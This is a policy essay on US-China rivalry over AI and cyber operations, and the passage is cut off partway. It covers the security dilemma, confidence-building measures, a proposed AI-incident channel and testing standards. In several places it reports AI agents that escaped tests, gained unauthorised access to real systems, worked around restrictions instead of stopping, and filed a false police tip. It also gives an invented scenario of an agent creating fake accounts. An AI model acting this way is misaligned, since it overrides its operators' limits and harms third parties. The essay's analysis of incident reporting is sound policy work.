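# Transparency, common standards and rules of conduct as remedies for AI and cyber rivalry between major powers

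## What states fear about each other's AI and cyber programmes

Major powers, above all the United States, China and Russia, distrust each other's work on artificial intelligence (AI) and on cyber operations, meaning intrusions into computer networks to spy, steal or do damage. To reduce this distrust, governments and researchers have proposed that rivals share more information, test AI systems by common standards, agree rules of conduct, or accept limits that outsiders can check. The rivals have more than one fear, and whether any of these measures would help depends on what those fears are.

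In the summer of 2026, the US and Chinese governments each worried about the hacking ability of the other country's AI models. In June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, described Claude Mythos, an AI model from the US company Anthropic, as a "cyber nuclear weapon" and argued that China needed its own, according to Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*. Five days later Mallett (2026), in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*, reported that a Chinese model could now match Mythos at spotting software vulnerabilities, and that the US government was worried. That model must already have been in development when Zhou spoke. In September Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a jump in hacking ability that endangers Chinese infrastructure. He was concerned about what the models could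 do and did not allege that anyone had used either against China, as Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, had voiced similar fears in June about frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced it to the absence of any authority above states that could make and enforce law between them. A householder can bar the windows without alarming the neighbours, but states have fewer such options. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade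 and isolate colonies. When Germany built a fleet of its own, Britain protested that the fleet could only be meant for attack. Jervis thought the British were half right but had overlooked how long their own navy had been able to threaten German colonies and trade.

The security dilemma gets worse when leaders do not see it. A government that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so it takes the rival's objections as evidence of bad intent. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, reasoned this way in 1949 when he told the Senate that any nation that felt threatened by the proposed NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them.

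Jervis modelled the choice as a game in which each of two states either cooperates (C), by holding back, or defects (D), by arming. In the Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who can trap a stag together or chase rabbits alone, a state ranks the outcomes CC, DC, DD, CD from best to worst, with its own move listed first. Mutual restraint is therefore the best outcome and holding back alone the worst. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, CC and DC change places because a state prefers exploiting a trusting rival to cooperating with it. Even in the Stag Hunt both states can end up armed, because a state that doubts its rival will arm, and voicing that doubt gives the rival a reason to arm too. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 that considered what would follow if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It favoured building and left out the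 case in which neither country built.

Jervis argues that the danger of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether an observer can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and a crisis rewards whoever strikes first | A dilemma remains, but both sides can be reasonably secure at once |
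| **Postures look different** | No dilemma, though aggression is possible; preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

How much states fear each other's AI and cyber programmes depends most on whether they can distinguish offensive capabilities from defensive ones. When they can, peaceful states can recognise each other and identify an aggressor by what it buys. Cyber operations and AI both make the two hard to tell apart.

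### Why an intrusion looks like an attack

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) extended the argument to computer networks. A state can build a missile at home and deploy it when needed, but it usually has to prepare a serious cyber attack inside the target's network. The attackers need access in advance to study the system, and they sometimes refine their code on a replica. So a state that only wants the option to attack later, as a deterrent or for a contingency, has to break in now. If the other side finds the intruders, it cannot tell why they broke in. It may conclude that the intrusion is routine, or that an attack is close and it should act first.

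States also break into foreign computers to defend their own networks. Buchanan reconstructs one such case using documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The agency's network defenders wanted to know more about a group of Chinese hackers and asked the agency's own hackers for help. The NSA hackers broke into five computers that the Chinese group used to launch its operations. They obtained source code, new tools and information on future targets, including biographies of White House officials. That information helped the defenders protect American networks. Anyone in Beijing who discovered the operation would still have found American hackers inside Chinese machines, even though its purpose was defensive.

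A spy satellite can watch an army from a distance, as a Lawfare review of Buchanan's book pointed out, but learning about an adversary's cyber operations usually requires breaking into its networks. Access gained for one purpose can also serve others. By Buchanan's account, the attacks that wiped computers at Sony and the oil company Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does.

US intelligence agencies believe China is making this kind of preparation. Their 2025 threat assessment, quoted by MeriTalk, describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to gain access to critical infrastructure so that China could attack it in a crisis or conflict. Beijing routinely denies conducting offensive cyber operations.

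### What AI adds

The same base AI model can summarise documents for a bank, label satellite images, pick out targets or automate parts of a cyber attack, so possessing one reveals little about its intended use. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, by Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), two of whom worked at OpenAI, argues that this blurs the distinctions on which stability depends, between offence and defence, accident and intent, and civilian and malicious use. It also makes lying easier, since the technology offers so little evidence of planned wrongdoing. Diplomats of the 1930s already complained that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at", but Jervis could point to forts and fixed guns, which cannot be used to invade. It is hard to name an AI equivalent, because a model that finds flaws in software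 can serve attackers as well as defenders.

AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), and the tests that should measure its capability are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore look at the same systems, each conclude that it is stronger, and enter a war expecting to win. One of them may not know that the other has already compromised its networks. According to *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, military power is also becoming harder for outsiders to judge as it moves into software. The same study raises the possibility that AI used to collect and analyse intelligence might make military power easier to see, but nobody has shown which effect is larger.

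States also have reason to fear accidents. Soldiers can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", an example from CNAS. An autonomous system follows its programming even where it no longer fits, and may do something its commanders neither intended nor foresaw. The other side sees only the act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies this as a particular hazard in military settings, where errors "can be interpreted as deliberate actions". A civilian case in July 2026 shows how long it can take to identify the source of such an accident. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the AI company Hugging Face reported a break-in by an AI agent it could not trace, and five days passed before OpenAI said publicly that the agent was its own and had escaped from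 a test. Those companies were on speaking terms. Five days would be a very long time for two states in a crisis to go without attribution, that is, without establishing who carried out an operation.

### Three different dangers

Jervis's game helps to separate fears that public debate tends to run together. Let $p$ be a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back, and let each pair of letters stand for the value the state puts on that outcome. Holding back then pays when

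$$p\,(CC - DC) > (1 - p)\,(DD - CD)$$

The left side is how much a state gains by cooperating with a cooperative rival rather than exploiting it. The right side is the harm it suffers if it alone holds back. A state may arm because its estimate $p$ is too low, because that harm is very large, or because the gain is small or negative.

Misunderstanding is the case where $p$ is wrong. The rival would have held back, or its alarming act was a mistake, but nobody knew. Information is the natural remedy. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) recounts an example from 2020, when US officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise American attack. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, reportedly promised to call a Chinese counterpart before any such attack.

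Fear of falling behind increases the right-hand side of the formula. If the two differences there are equal, a state will hold back whenever it thinks its rival more likely than not to do the same. If the harm of being left behind is nine times as large as the disadvantage of exploiting the rival, the state needs to be more than 90 per cent sure. Talk of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, raises the required confidence further, because some writers think that the first state to build it could dominate all others. Rendall and colleagues consider whether a state might attack to prevent this. They find reasons for doubt, since leaders may dismiss the prospect as science fiction, strikes on an AI programme might not work, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. However, they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

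A more ordinary effect is that militaries expecting their rivals to field new systems first are tempted to cut testing short, which CNAS calls a "race to the bottom" on safety. In 2021 the study described talk of an AI arms race as overblown and military spending on AI as modest. But by March 2026, the US intelligence agencies' annual assessment treated AI as central to national security and China as the most prominent competitor, according to *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026).

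Reassuring words do little for a state that fears falling behind, and a truthful report that its rival is ahead could make matters worse. A limit that binds both sides and that each can inspect might help, as might measures that make being behind less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive lead in AI against its adversaries. It concludes that this would be very hard if they were already convinced the United States would do so, and more useful if they were uncertain.

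In a real conflict of aims, the left-hand side is negative, and no value of $p$ will produce restraint. Some of the US–Chinese rivalry over AI looks like this. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* quotes President Donald Trump as saying in September 2026, "We're leading China in AI... and frankly I want to keep it that way". In the same report, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing describes a Chinese worry that "security" will be used to restrict China's technology. Neither side has misunderstood the other, so the remedies are defence, deterrence and bargaining over the dispute itself. Treating such a conflict as a misunderstanding can be disastrous. Jervis gives the standard example of British leaders who believed that fear and error had caused the First World War and so were too ready to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

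One event can fit all three descriptions, which makes it hard for policymakers to interpret. Volt Typhoon might be a hedge that American officials see as more hostile than it is, a response to the United States' lead in cyber tools, or preparation for a war over Taiwan. Access to an electricity company's network would look much the same in each case.

### Telling, promising and being checked

The proposed remedies differ mainly in how much a rival must take on trust. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a usually voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice, meant to prevent misunderstanding between states. The United Nations defines CBMs as "planned procedures" to prevent hostilities, avert escalation, reduce tension and build trust (quoted in Puscas, 2022, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*). A transparency measure is a CBM that discloses information, such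 as a military doctrine, a test method or an incident. A norm is a shared expectation of how states should behave, whether or not it is legally binding. Verification means independently checking that a state is doing what it agreed to do.

These measures form a rough scale. At one end, a state shares information, for example by announcing an exercise or explaining an accident, and other states must decide whether to believe it. Further along, a state makes a promise, as it does when it accepts a norm, and others must trust its future conduct as well as its words. At the far end, a state allows others to verify its conduct. This requires the least trust but the most access, which secretive militaries are most reluctant to give. Legal force is separate, since a treaty can bind its members without providing for inspectors. Most confidence-building measures (CBMs) are near the information-sharing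 end, although some are promises to refrain from something.

A technical standard is an agreed specification or method, for example for testing a system or describing an incident. It can make disclosures comparable, promises precise and checks possible, so it has no single place on the scale. A standard alone does not commit anyone to disclose information, make promises or accept checks.

Among these remedies, sharing information has the longest record between hostile powers. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington still sent urgent messages by telegraph, and their ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled praying that the messenger would go straight to the Western Union office. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct hotline the following year. In 1971 they also agreed to tell each other about accidents involving nuclear weapons and to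 give warning of planned missile launches, an agreement Ruhl offers as a model for AI. The term "confidence-building measure" (CBM) entered diplomacy with the Helsinki conference of 1975, where 35 states took up the exchange of information about military activities, including giving notice of them and inviting observers. These measures did not resolve the disputes behind the Cold War. CBMs do not address the root causes of a conflict, as Puscas says, and although states are drawn to them because they are voluntary, this also makes them hard to verify and easy to abandon.

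### The positions in dispute

Five positions have grown out of this history.

- Supporters of voluntary notification and communication want rivals to warn each other of risky activities and explain accidents fast, because this is cheap and needs little trust.
- Supporters of common technical standards and joint testing think that states must first agree how to measure an AI system and describe its failures, or their disclosures will mean little.
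- Supporters of rules of conduct want states to declare certain acts off limits, by voluntary norm or binding law, so that a breach has a price.
- Supporters of verified limits hold that a state afraid of falling behind will restrain itself only if it can check that its rival does too.
- Sceptics of transparency reply that disclosures can be false, selective or useful to an enemy, and that a state should rely on its own defences and strength.

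They disagree about three questions of fact: whether knowing more about a rival's programme slows a race or speeds it up, whether states keep voluntary commitments once doing so is against their interests, and whether the United States and China can cooperate on the dangers of AI while each is trying to get ahead of the other.

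## The case for voluntary notification and communication

Two governments that completely distrust each other can still both want to avoid a war that neither chose. Supporters of voluntary notification build on that shared interest. The steps they propose, such as a hotline that is always staffed, are meant to clear up misunderstandings, not to ease the fear of falling behind or resolve a real conflict of aims.

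Rival powers can have reason to notify and communicate with each other even without goodwill. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have kept up unofficial talks on AI and national security through periods of high tension. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), mutual interest rather than trust sustained the talks, because both governments could see that AI might make unintended escalation more likely. Ruhl's argument for a hotline, published by Lawfare, applies a principle from safety engineering: governments should try to prevent AI accidents, but they also need a second layer of defence for when prevention fails.

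### Signals between militaries

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made the military version of this argument in their 2021 CNAS study. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow accepted that they might one day fight, but each wanted any war to result from a deliberate decision, not an accident. Horowitz and Scharre think today's powers have the same interest when it comes to military AI. They presented their measures as ideas to examine, each with drawbacks, and did not advocate any of them.

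The simplest measure is for rival powers to talk to each other. Before a navy sends an autonomous vessel into disputed waters, for example, its officers could explain to the other side how the vessel will behave and answer questions. If the talks are private, the officers don't have to sound tough for a domestic audience. Such talks are hardest to arrange when trust is lowest, which is also when they would help most.

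Their most developed idea is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. It draws on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between US and Soviet ships and set up regular consultations. It also draws on prize law, the rules that European states developed over several centuries for warships and privateers. Much like a drone that has lost its radio link, those ships operated beyond the reach of their governments, so the rules had to specify in advance which vessels they could attack and how they should identify themselves.

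Outsiders cannot read a drone's code, which seriously hinders verification, but they can watch what it does. Horowitz and Scharre therefore favour rules about visible behaviour, ideally ones that states would harm their own interests by breaking. For example, a state could declare that its drones will fire only if fired upon. This rule could be stable if every state adopted it. A state could also announce it alone and suggest that others follow, as a driver might announce that he will keep to the right and suggest that everyone else do the same. Such rules fail when following them would make a weapon useless. In the First World War, submarines could obey prize law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare.

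Militaries could also mark their autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals that show each system's level of autonomy. A state could easily lie with a painted mark because it has no connection to the software, whereas a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath sends a signal that is hard to fake. Even a mark applied in good faith might mislead, since operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems. A related proposal would keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, but this is harder to apply in disputed territory, where staying away can look like giving up a claim.

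Horowitz and Scharre suggest that nuclear states promise to keep a human in control of every launch decision, and to put nuclear weapons only on bombers, submarines and other reusable platforms that have a crew aboard. The first promise would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. Some states might want such a system, because a government confident of retaliation has less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic version, called Perimeter. States would give up less by making the second promise, because as far as Horowitz and Scharre knew in 2021, no state had deployed an uncrewed nuclear platform, although Russia was reportedly developing an undersea one.

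They worry little about cheating on the launch promise, since most states would sign only if they already kept humans in charge. That also means the promise would not change much, but it would reassure other states and make it more awkward for a later government to reverse course.

### Measures that companies can take

Militaries do not build most frontier models. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, held a workshop on what could reduce misunderstanding between states when the technology belongs to companies. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*, list the measures that participants identified:

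- crisis hotlines
- sharing reports of incidents
- system cards and similar documents, in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks
- watermarks and other means of showing where a piece of content came from
- joint red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis
- sharing datasets and tests

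A company can publish a system card without consulting diplomats, whereas a hotline requires both governments to take part. Analysts in a rival country can read the card on the same day as customers.

Shoker and colleagues give several reasons for starting with voluntary measures. A government reluctant to stake its reputation on a treaty may still try a measure it can drop later. Fewer parties need to bargain, which saves time. The measures can also become more specific as people learn what AI models can do, which matters because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it.

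For AI in particular, they also argue that rivals could share research into making models safe and keep research into making them more capable to themselves, because the two are largely separate. Horowitz and Scharre are less comfortable with this, because a rival that learns how to test its military AI properly will have fewer accidents but also more reliable weapons. Each government would have to judge whether a reliable enemy system is more dangerous to it than an unreliable one, and the answer is probably different for a system that warns of missile attack than for one that guides missiles.

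### What governments would accept

At a closed workshop in late May 2024, Puscas and colleagues at UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, asked government delegates from every UN regional group to score sixteen possible measures, arranged under ten headings. The delegates scored each measure for "acceptability", meaning political acceptance and feasibility, and for "impact", meaning the good they expected it to do. Both scales were 1 (none), 2 (low), 3 (moderate) and 4 (high). The table shows eight of the measures.

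| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly commit to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Hold unofficial exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military exchanges on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree principles for high-risk uses, for example in a joint declaration | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state reviews the legality of AI-enabled weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
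| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Across all sixteen options, the average scores for acceptability and impact are almost identical, at about 3.2, so delegates did not see useful measures as generally unacceptable. The two scores differ more when the options are compared by the political burden they place on governments. A national strategy, which a government can write by itself, scored highest for acceptability, and Puscas suggests that the light political burden helps to explain this. Delegates expected it to do less to build confidence abroad. They expected the most impact from an agreement on high-risk uses, but its acceptability score was 0.4 below its impact score, the widest such gap in the survey. Puscas says this is likely because the option came with a politically binding document.

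The military exchanges are a useful comparison because they also deal with dangerous uses of AI but require only discussion. They scored well on both scales. The delegates also rated paying to train other countries' legal reviewers as more acceptable (3.3) than publishing information about their own reviews (3.0). States seem more willing to talk, and to some extent to spend money, than to disclose information or make commitments.

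A UN expert group may have scored poorly because small delegations struggle to staff existing meetings and some states worry about duplicating other negotiations. The delegates were not rejecting the subject itself, since informal exchanges between national experts on AI safety, which need no new institution, scored 3.1 for acceptability and 3.3 for impact.

Puscas calls these numbers illustrative and warns that a larger group might have answered differently. Most of the scores are within half a point of one another, and a few delegates could have reversed some of the smaller gaps by answering differently. The workshop's confidentiality rule conceals how each state voted, so readers can't tell from the survey what the United States, China or Russia would accept. The "impact" scores were diplomats' forecasts, since almost none of the measures existed for AI at the time.

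### A line between Washington and Beijing

The most detailed recent proposal concerns AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. In 2026 Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, published *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a provisional design for a channel through which the United States and China could notify each other of such events. Their examples include an autonomous system that malfunctions, a criminal group that steals a frontier model, and a hijacked system that attacks infrastructure in several countries at once. In September the two governments agreed to set up a mechanism of this general kind.

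The United States and China already have direct lines of communication, including the Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. The stated aims of a notification procedure for that link, published by the USC US-China Institute, include avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation". Elmgren and Koh object that officials need 48 hours' notice to set up a call on the link, that nobody on it has the expertise to judge an AI failure, and that Beijing has sometimes let calls on existing lines go unanswered.

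Their proposed channel is designed to address these complaints. It would be bilateral, because the two countries lead in frontier AI and a small group is easier to coordinate. It would carry only technical information about incidents, and officials would use it routinely so that it still worked in an emergency. Both governments would formally recognise it, with provision for renewal, but neither would take on an enforceable commitment. Civilian agencies would run it, because military contacts are often among the first that governments cut when relations sour. It could expand later.

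Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side of an AI centre, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that deals with frontier developers and tests some models before release. The State Department already runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction centres, with a diplomat in charge and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI centre might pair a diplomat with a deputy from CAISI. For the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator, which would combine the ministry's diplomats with the CAC's technical staff. It might even make sense for the CAC to lead.

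Others doubt that an organisation chart will be enough. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and authorise a response, leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process". American politics may also disrupt the pairing. Sheehan noted in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent appeared to be leading for the United States, which would make He Lifeng, the Politburo member in charge of economic relations, the natural counterpart. Sheehan also recommends the CAC for testing and standards.

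Elmgren and Koh exclude attribution from the channel, along with intelligence exchange and wider arguments about AI policy. A government that believes the other has attacked it should say so elsewhere. The reasons follow from their other principles. An accusation would bring the political dispute into a technical channel and give the accused government a motive to stop answering. Proving the accusation might require revealing how an intelligence agency traced the intruder, which would give the other side an advantage. Proof would also take time, and an engineer can disconnect a server before anyone has established who is to blame.

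This exclusion means that the channel would not cover some of the cases governments fear most, such as Volt Typhoon, the campaign that US officials describe as Chinese preparation for attacks on American infrastructure. It would still cover dangers that both sides can discuss without accusing each other, and there is some agreement on what these are. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, also suggest organising talks around shared risks such as malfunctions and misuse by non-state groups. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would likewise limit talks to technical problems and exclude export controls.

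American officials may fear that China will demand concessions in return for taking part. Elmgren and Koh answer that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both expect to benefit from it, and they see signs that both now do. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. That September, a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Anthropic's limited release of Mythos seems to have pushed the Trump administration towards closer oversight of frontier models.

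An emergency hotline works better if the people at each end already know each other, so Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings in which officials and technical experts would agree on definitions and notification procedures, share information and review incidents. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the US and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. The agreement shows that the two countries can sustain a narrow dialogue, but it is weaker evidence that dialogue prevents incidents, since Horowitz and Scharre observe that dangerous encounters between US and Chinese ships and aircraft have continued.

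### An incident, hour by hour

An invented case shows how the IAPS channel might work. A US company is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself. A configuration error leaves the test connected to the open internet. The agent cannot finish its task with the material provided, so it goes to a Chinese ministry's licensing website, opens 40 accounts under made-up names and files 300 applications. Engineers notice eleven hours later and shut the agent down.

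Most parts of this story have a precedent. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, and several models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October, describes actions its Claude models took on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most of those cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

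In the invented case, the company calls CAISI, whose engineers check the account and fill in a standard form. The State Department sends the form to the Chinese foreign ministry and the CAC at the same time, and the CAC passes it to the website's operators. *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification*, a later IAPS memo, recommends a standard text template for serious incidents. Text works well because network addresses are easy to garble over the phone and a written notice can be sent without arranging a call. The form might look like this.

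| Part of the notice | Entry | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent under test in the United States opened accounts and filed false applications | Look for false filings first |
| Traces | Start and end times, network addresses, the 40 account names | Find the activity in its own logs and separate it from other intrusions |
| Current state | The company has shut the agent down | Treat any further activity as a new event |
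| Not yet known | Whether the agent copied data or visited other ministries | Check those things itself |
| Next contact | One engineer and one official, with an update within 24 hours | Ask questions |

The official in the last row is a point of contact, someone a state names to receive urgent messages, and the UN already keeps a directory of such people for cyber incidents. The form leaves out how the model works, how it scored on other tests, what the company was trying to measure and who is legally responsible. It does have to state that the agent was American. The exclusion of attribution doesn't cover that, because it bars one side from accusing the other, not from acknowledging its own agent. The purpose of the notice is to make that acknowledgement, which spares the recipient the days of uncertainty that Hugging Face went through before OpenAI identified its escaped agent.

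Beijing can now cancel the accounts, warn other ministries and decide not to treat the episode as an attack. It can also publish the notice and denounce the United States. A voluntary channel cannot prevent this, and a government that expects to be denounced will be tempted to say nothing and hope nobody notices.

### Three ways a notice could fail

This case might not count as an AI incident under Elmgren and Koh's definition. An incident must endanger life or property in a way that "requires an urgent large-scale response", and 300 bogus applications do not. But they also want the channel to handle unintended effects across borders, which occurred here. They propose three tiers of use, building on a distinction that the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, draws between formally reporting an incident and sharing information in a continuing relationship. The invented case probably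 belongs with routine sharing. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, would include it because they count events that could have caused harm as well as those that did.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (2026) identifies loss of control over an AI system as one of the areas where definitions are weakest, and concludes that rules for escalating a case cannot work as intended without agreed definitions and data. But the delegates at UNIDIR's workshop pointed out that states agreed on confidence-building measures for outer space without ever defining a space weapon.

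That answer is good enough for a voluntary notice, because a worried official can send one whatever the definition says. But it does not help a government interpret the absence of a notice. If the two governments have never agreed which events call for one, Beijing cannot infer that nothing has gone wrong in an American laboratory when it receives no notice, because somebody in Washington may have thought the event too small to report. Agreed thresholds would make silence informative, so Godek and Elmgren are right to put shared definitions first on their list.

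A government also cannot report what its companies have not told it. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. American developers have been more open with the public. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies and found that 60 per cent of the American firms published detailed information about new risks, while none of the Chinese firms did. Each government may therefore have different gaps in what it knows. Beijing can order a company to report but has few public disclosures to check the report against. Washington has many public disclosures but has had to rely more on companies to come forward.

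Sometimes the company does not know either. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a Claude model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July, and that about two months passed before anyone detected and reported it. Even a fast line between two capitals would not have helped. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, but argue for setting up the channel anyway because it will take time to negotiate and the risks are growing quickly. This seems reasonable as long as officials do not assume that a working channel means reporting inside each country works too. In the invented case, the delay that matters falls entirely between the agent's first false account and the company's call to CAISI.

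The hardest objection to voluntary notification is that a state can lie in its notice. A state that deliberately broke into a ministry's network could blame a runaway test. The recipient could catch false times, addresses or accounts by comparing them with its own logs, but it could not check the claim that the intrusion was unintentional.

Even so, the notice can carry information. Let $q$ be the recipient's estimate, before it hears anything, that the intrusion was an accident. Let $a$ be the chance that a state would send a notice after a real accident, and $b$ the chance that it would send a false one after a deliberate intrusion. Once a notice arrives, the estimate should become

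$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}$$

How strongly a notice suggests an accident depends on how much smaller $b$ is than $a$, and that depends on timing. Spies whose intrusion is still secret have a strong reason not to send a notice, because it would show the defenders where to look. Suppose the recipient initially thinks an accident and espionage are equally likely, honest states send a notice 80 per cent of the time, and undiscovered spies do so 5 per cent of the time. After receiving a notice, the recipient should be about 94 per cent confident that the intrusion was an accident. But if the spies know they have been discovered, they have nothing to lose by offering an excuse. If they do so 60 per cent of the time, the same notice raises the recipient's confidence to only 57 per cent. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why an early notice is more credible than a late one, apart from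 the benefit of calming people sooner.

A state could still disclose a minor foothold to distract from a more important one, so a recipient should keep searching after it receives a notice. Honest mistakes are probably more common. Puscas found them in the declarations that states exchange under the Biological Weapons Convention, where officials sometimes submit wrong information because they are short of time or their agencies have failed to coordinate. Such errors look like deceit to a suspicious reader. The line for what the sender does not yet know is therefore one of the most useful on the form. If the American notice had declared that the agent copied no data, and Chinese engineers then found that it had, Beijing would have good reason to doubt the rest of the notice.

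## The case for common technical standards and joint testing

Chinese officials who received a notice about an escaped American AI agent would want to know how good it was at hacking. A test score could help only if they knew which test the company had used, how many attempts the agent had and what counted as success. Supporters of common technical standards think that rivals will misread each other less often if they measure AI systems in the same way. They also think that governments cannot agree on which systems are dangerous until they agree on how to test them.

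Differences of method can change a score a great deal. Suppose a model has a chance $s$ of completing a hacking task on any one attempt, and each attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of succeeding at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

If a model has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt, a laboratory that allows one attempt will report a score of 10 per cent, while a laboratory that allows ten and counts any success will report 65 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how reliable the model is and the second measures what an attacker willing to keep trying could achieve with it. Two governments that compared the scores without knowing how many attempts each laboratory allowed would think they had tested very different models.

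### How a standard gains force

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42. It belongs to JTC 1, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), 49 of them were full participants and 26 were observers by September 2025. The committee had published 40 standards and was working on 61 more projects.

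A standard begins as a proposal for a new project. If the members accept it, a working group of experts writes a draft. The national bodies comment and vote on successive versions, and a final vote decides whether ISO and IEC publish the result as a voluntary standard.

The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is voluntary, but companies and countries can still come under pressure to adopt it. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023 to set requirements for how organisations manage their AI. India adopted it unchanged the following July as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), and the Slovenian standards institute has published the European version (SIST, 2026). Auditors can certify that a company meets the requirements, and customers and regulators can then ask for the certificate. A further standard, 42006, sets out what those auditors must know. Trade law adds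 to the pressure, since a World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

This gives states a reason to fight over what a standard contains. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese organisations that pushed standards favouring themselves through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The trade agreement gave these organisations a justification for enforcing the standards on foreign companies in China. But Bucknall and colleagues regard this misuse as the exception, and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

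The United States has the stronger position in SC 42. ANSI runs the secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, will chair the committee until the end of 2027, according to ISO. Of the 19 posts listed in the 2025 business plan, Americans held four and a Chinese expert held one, as head of the working group on computational approaches. This imbalance has not produced deadlock. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing, and unanimous votes are the default in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

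Unanimity is easier to reach when the stakes are low, though, as with a standard on data quality, which threatens no country's armed forces. If a standard determined which country's models counted as dangerous, each side would have a reason to prefer a test that its rival's models failed.

### Good management and dangerous abilities

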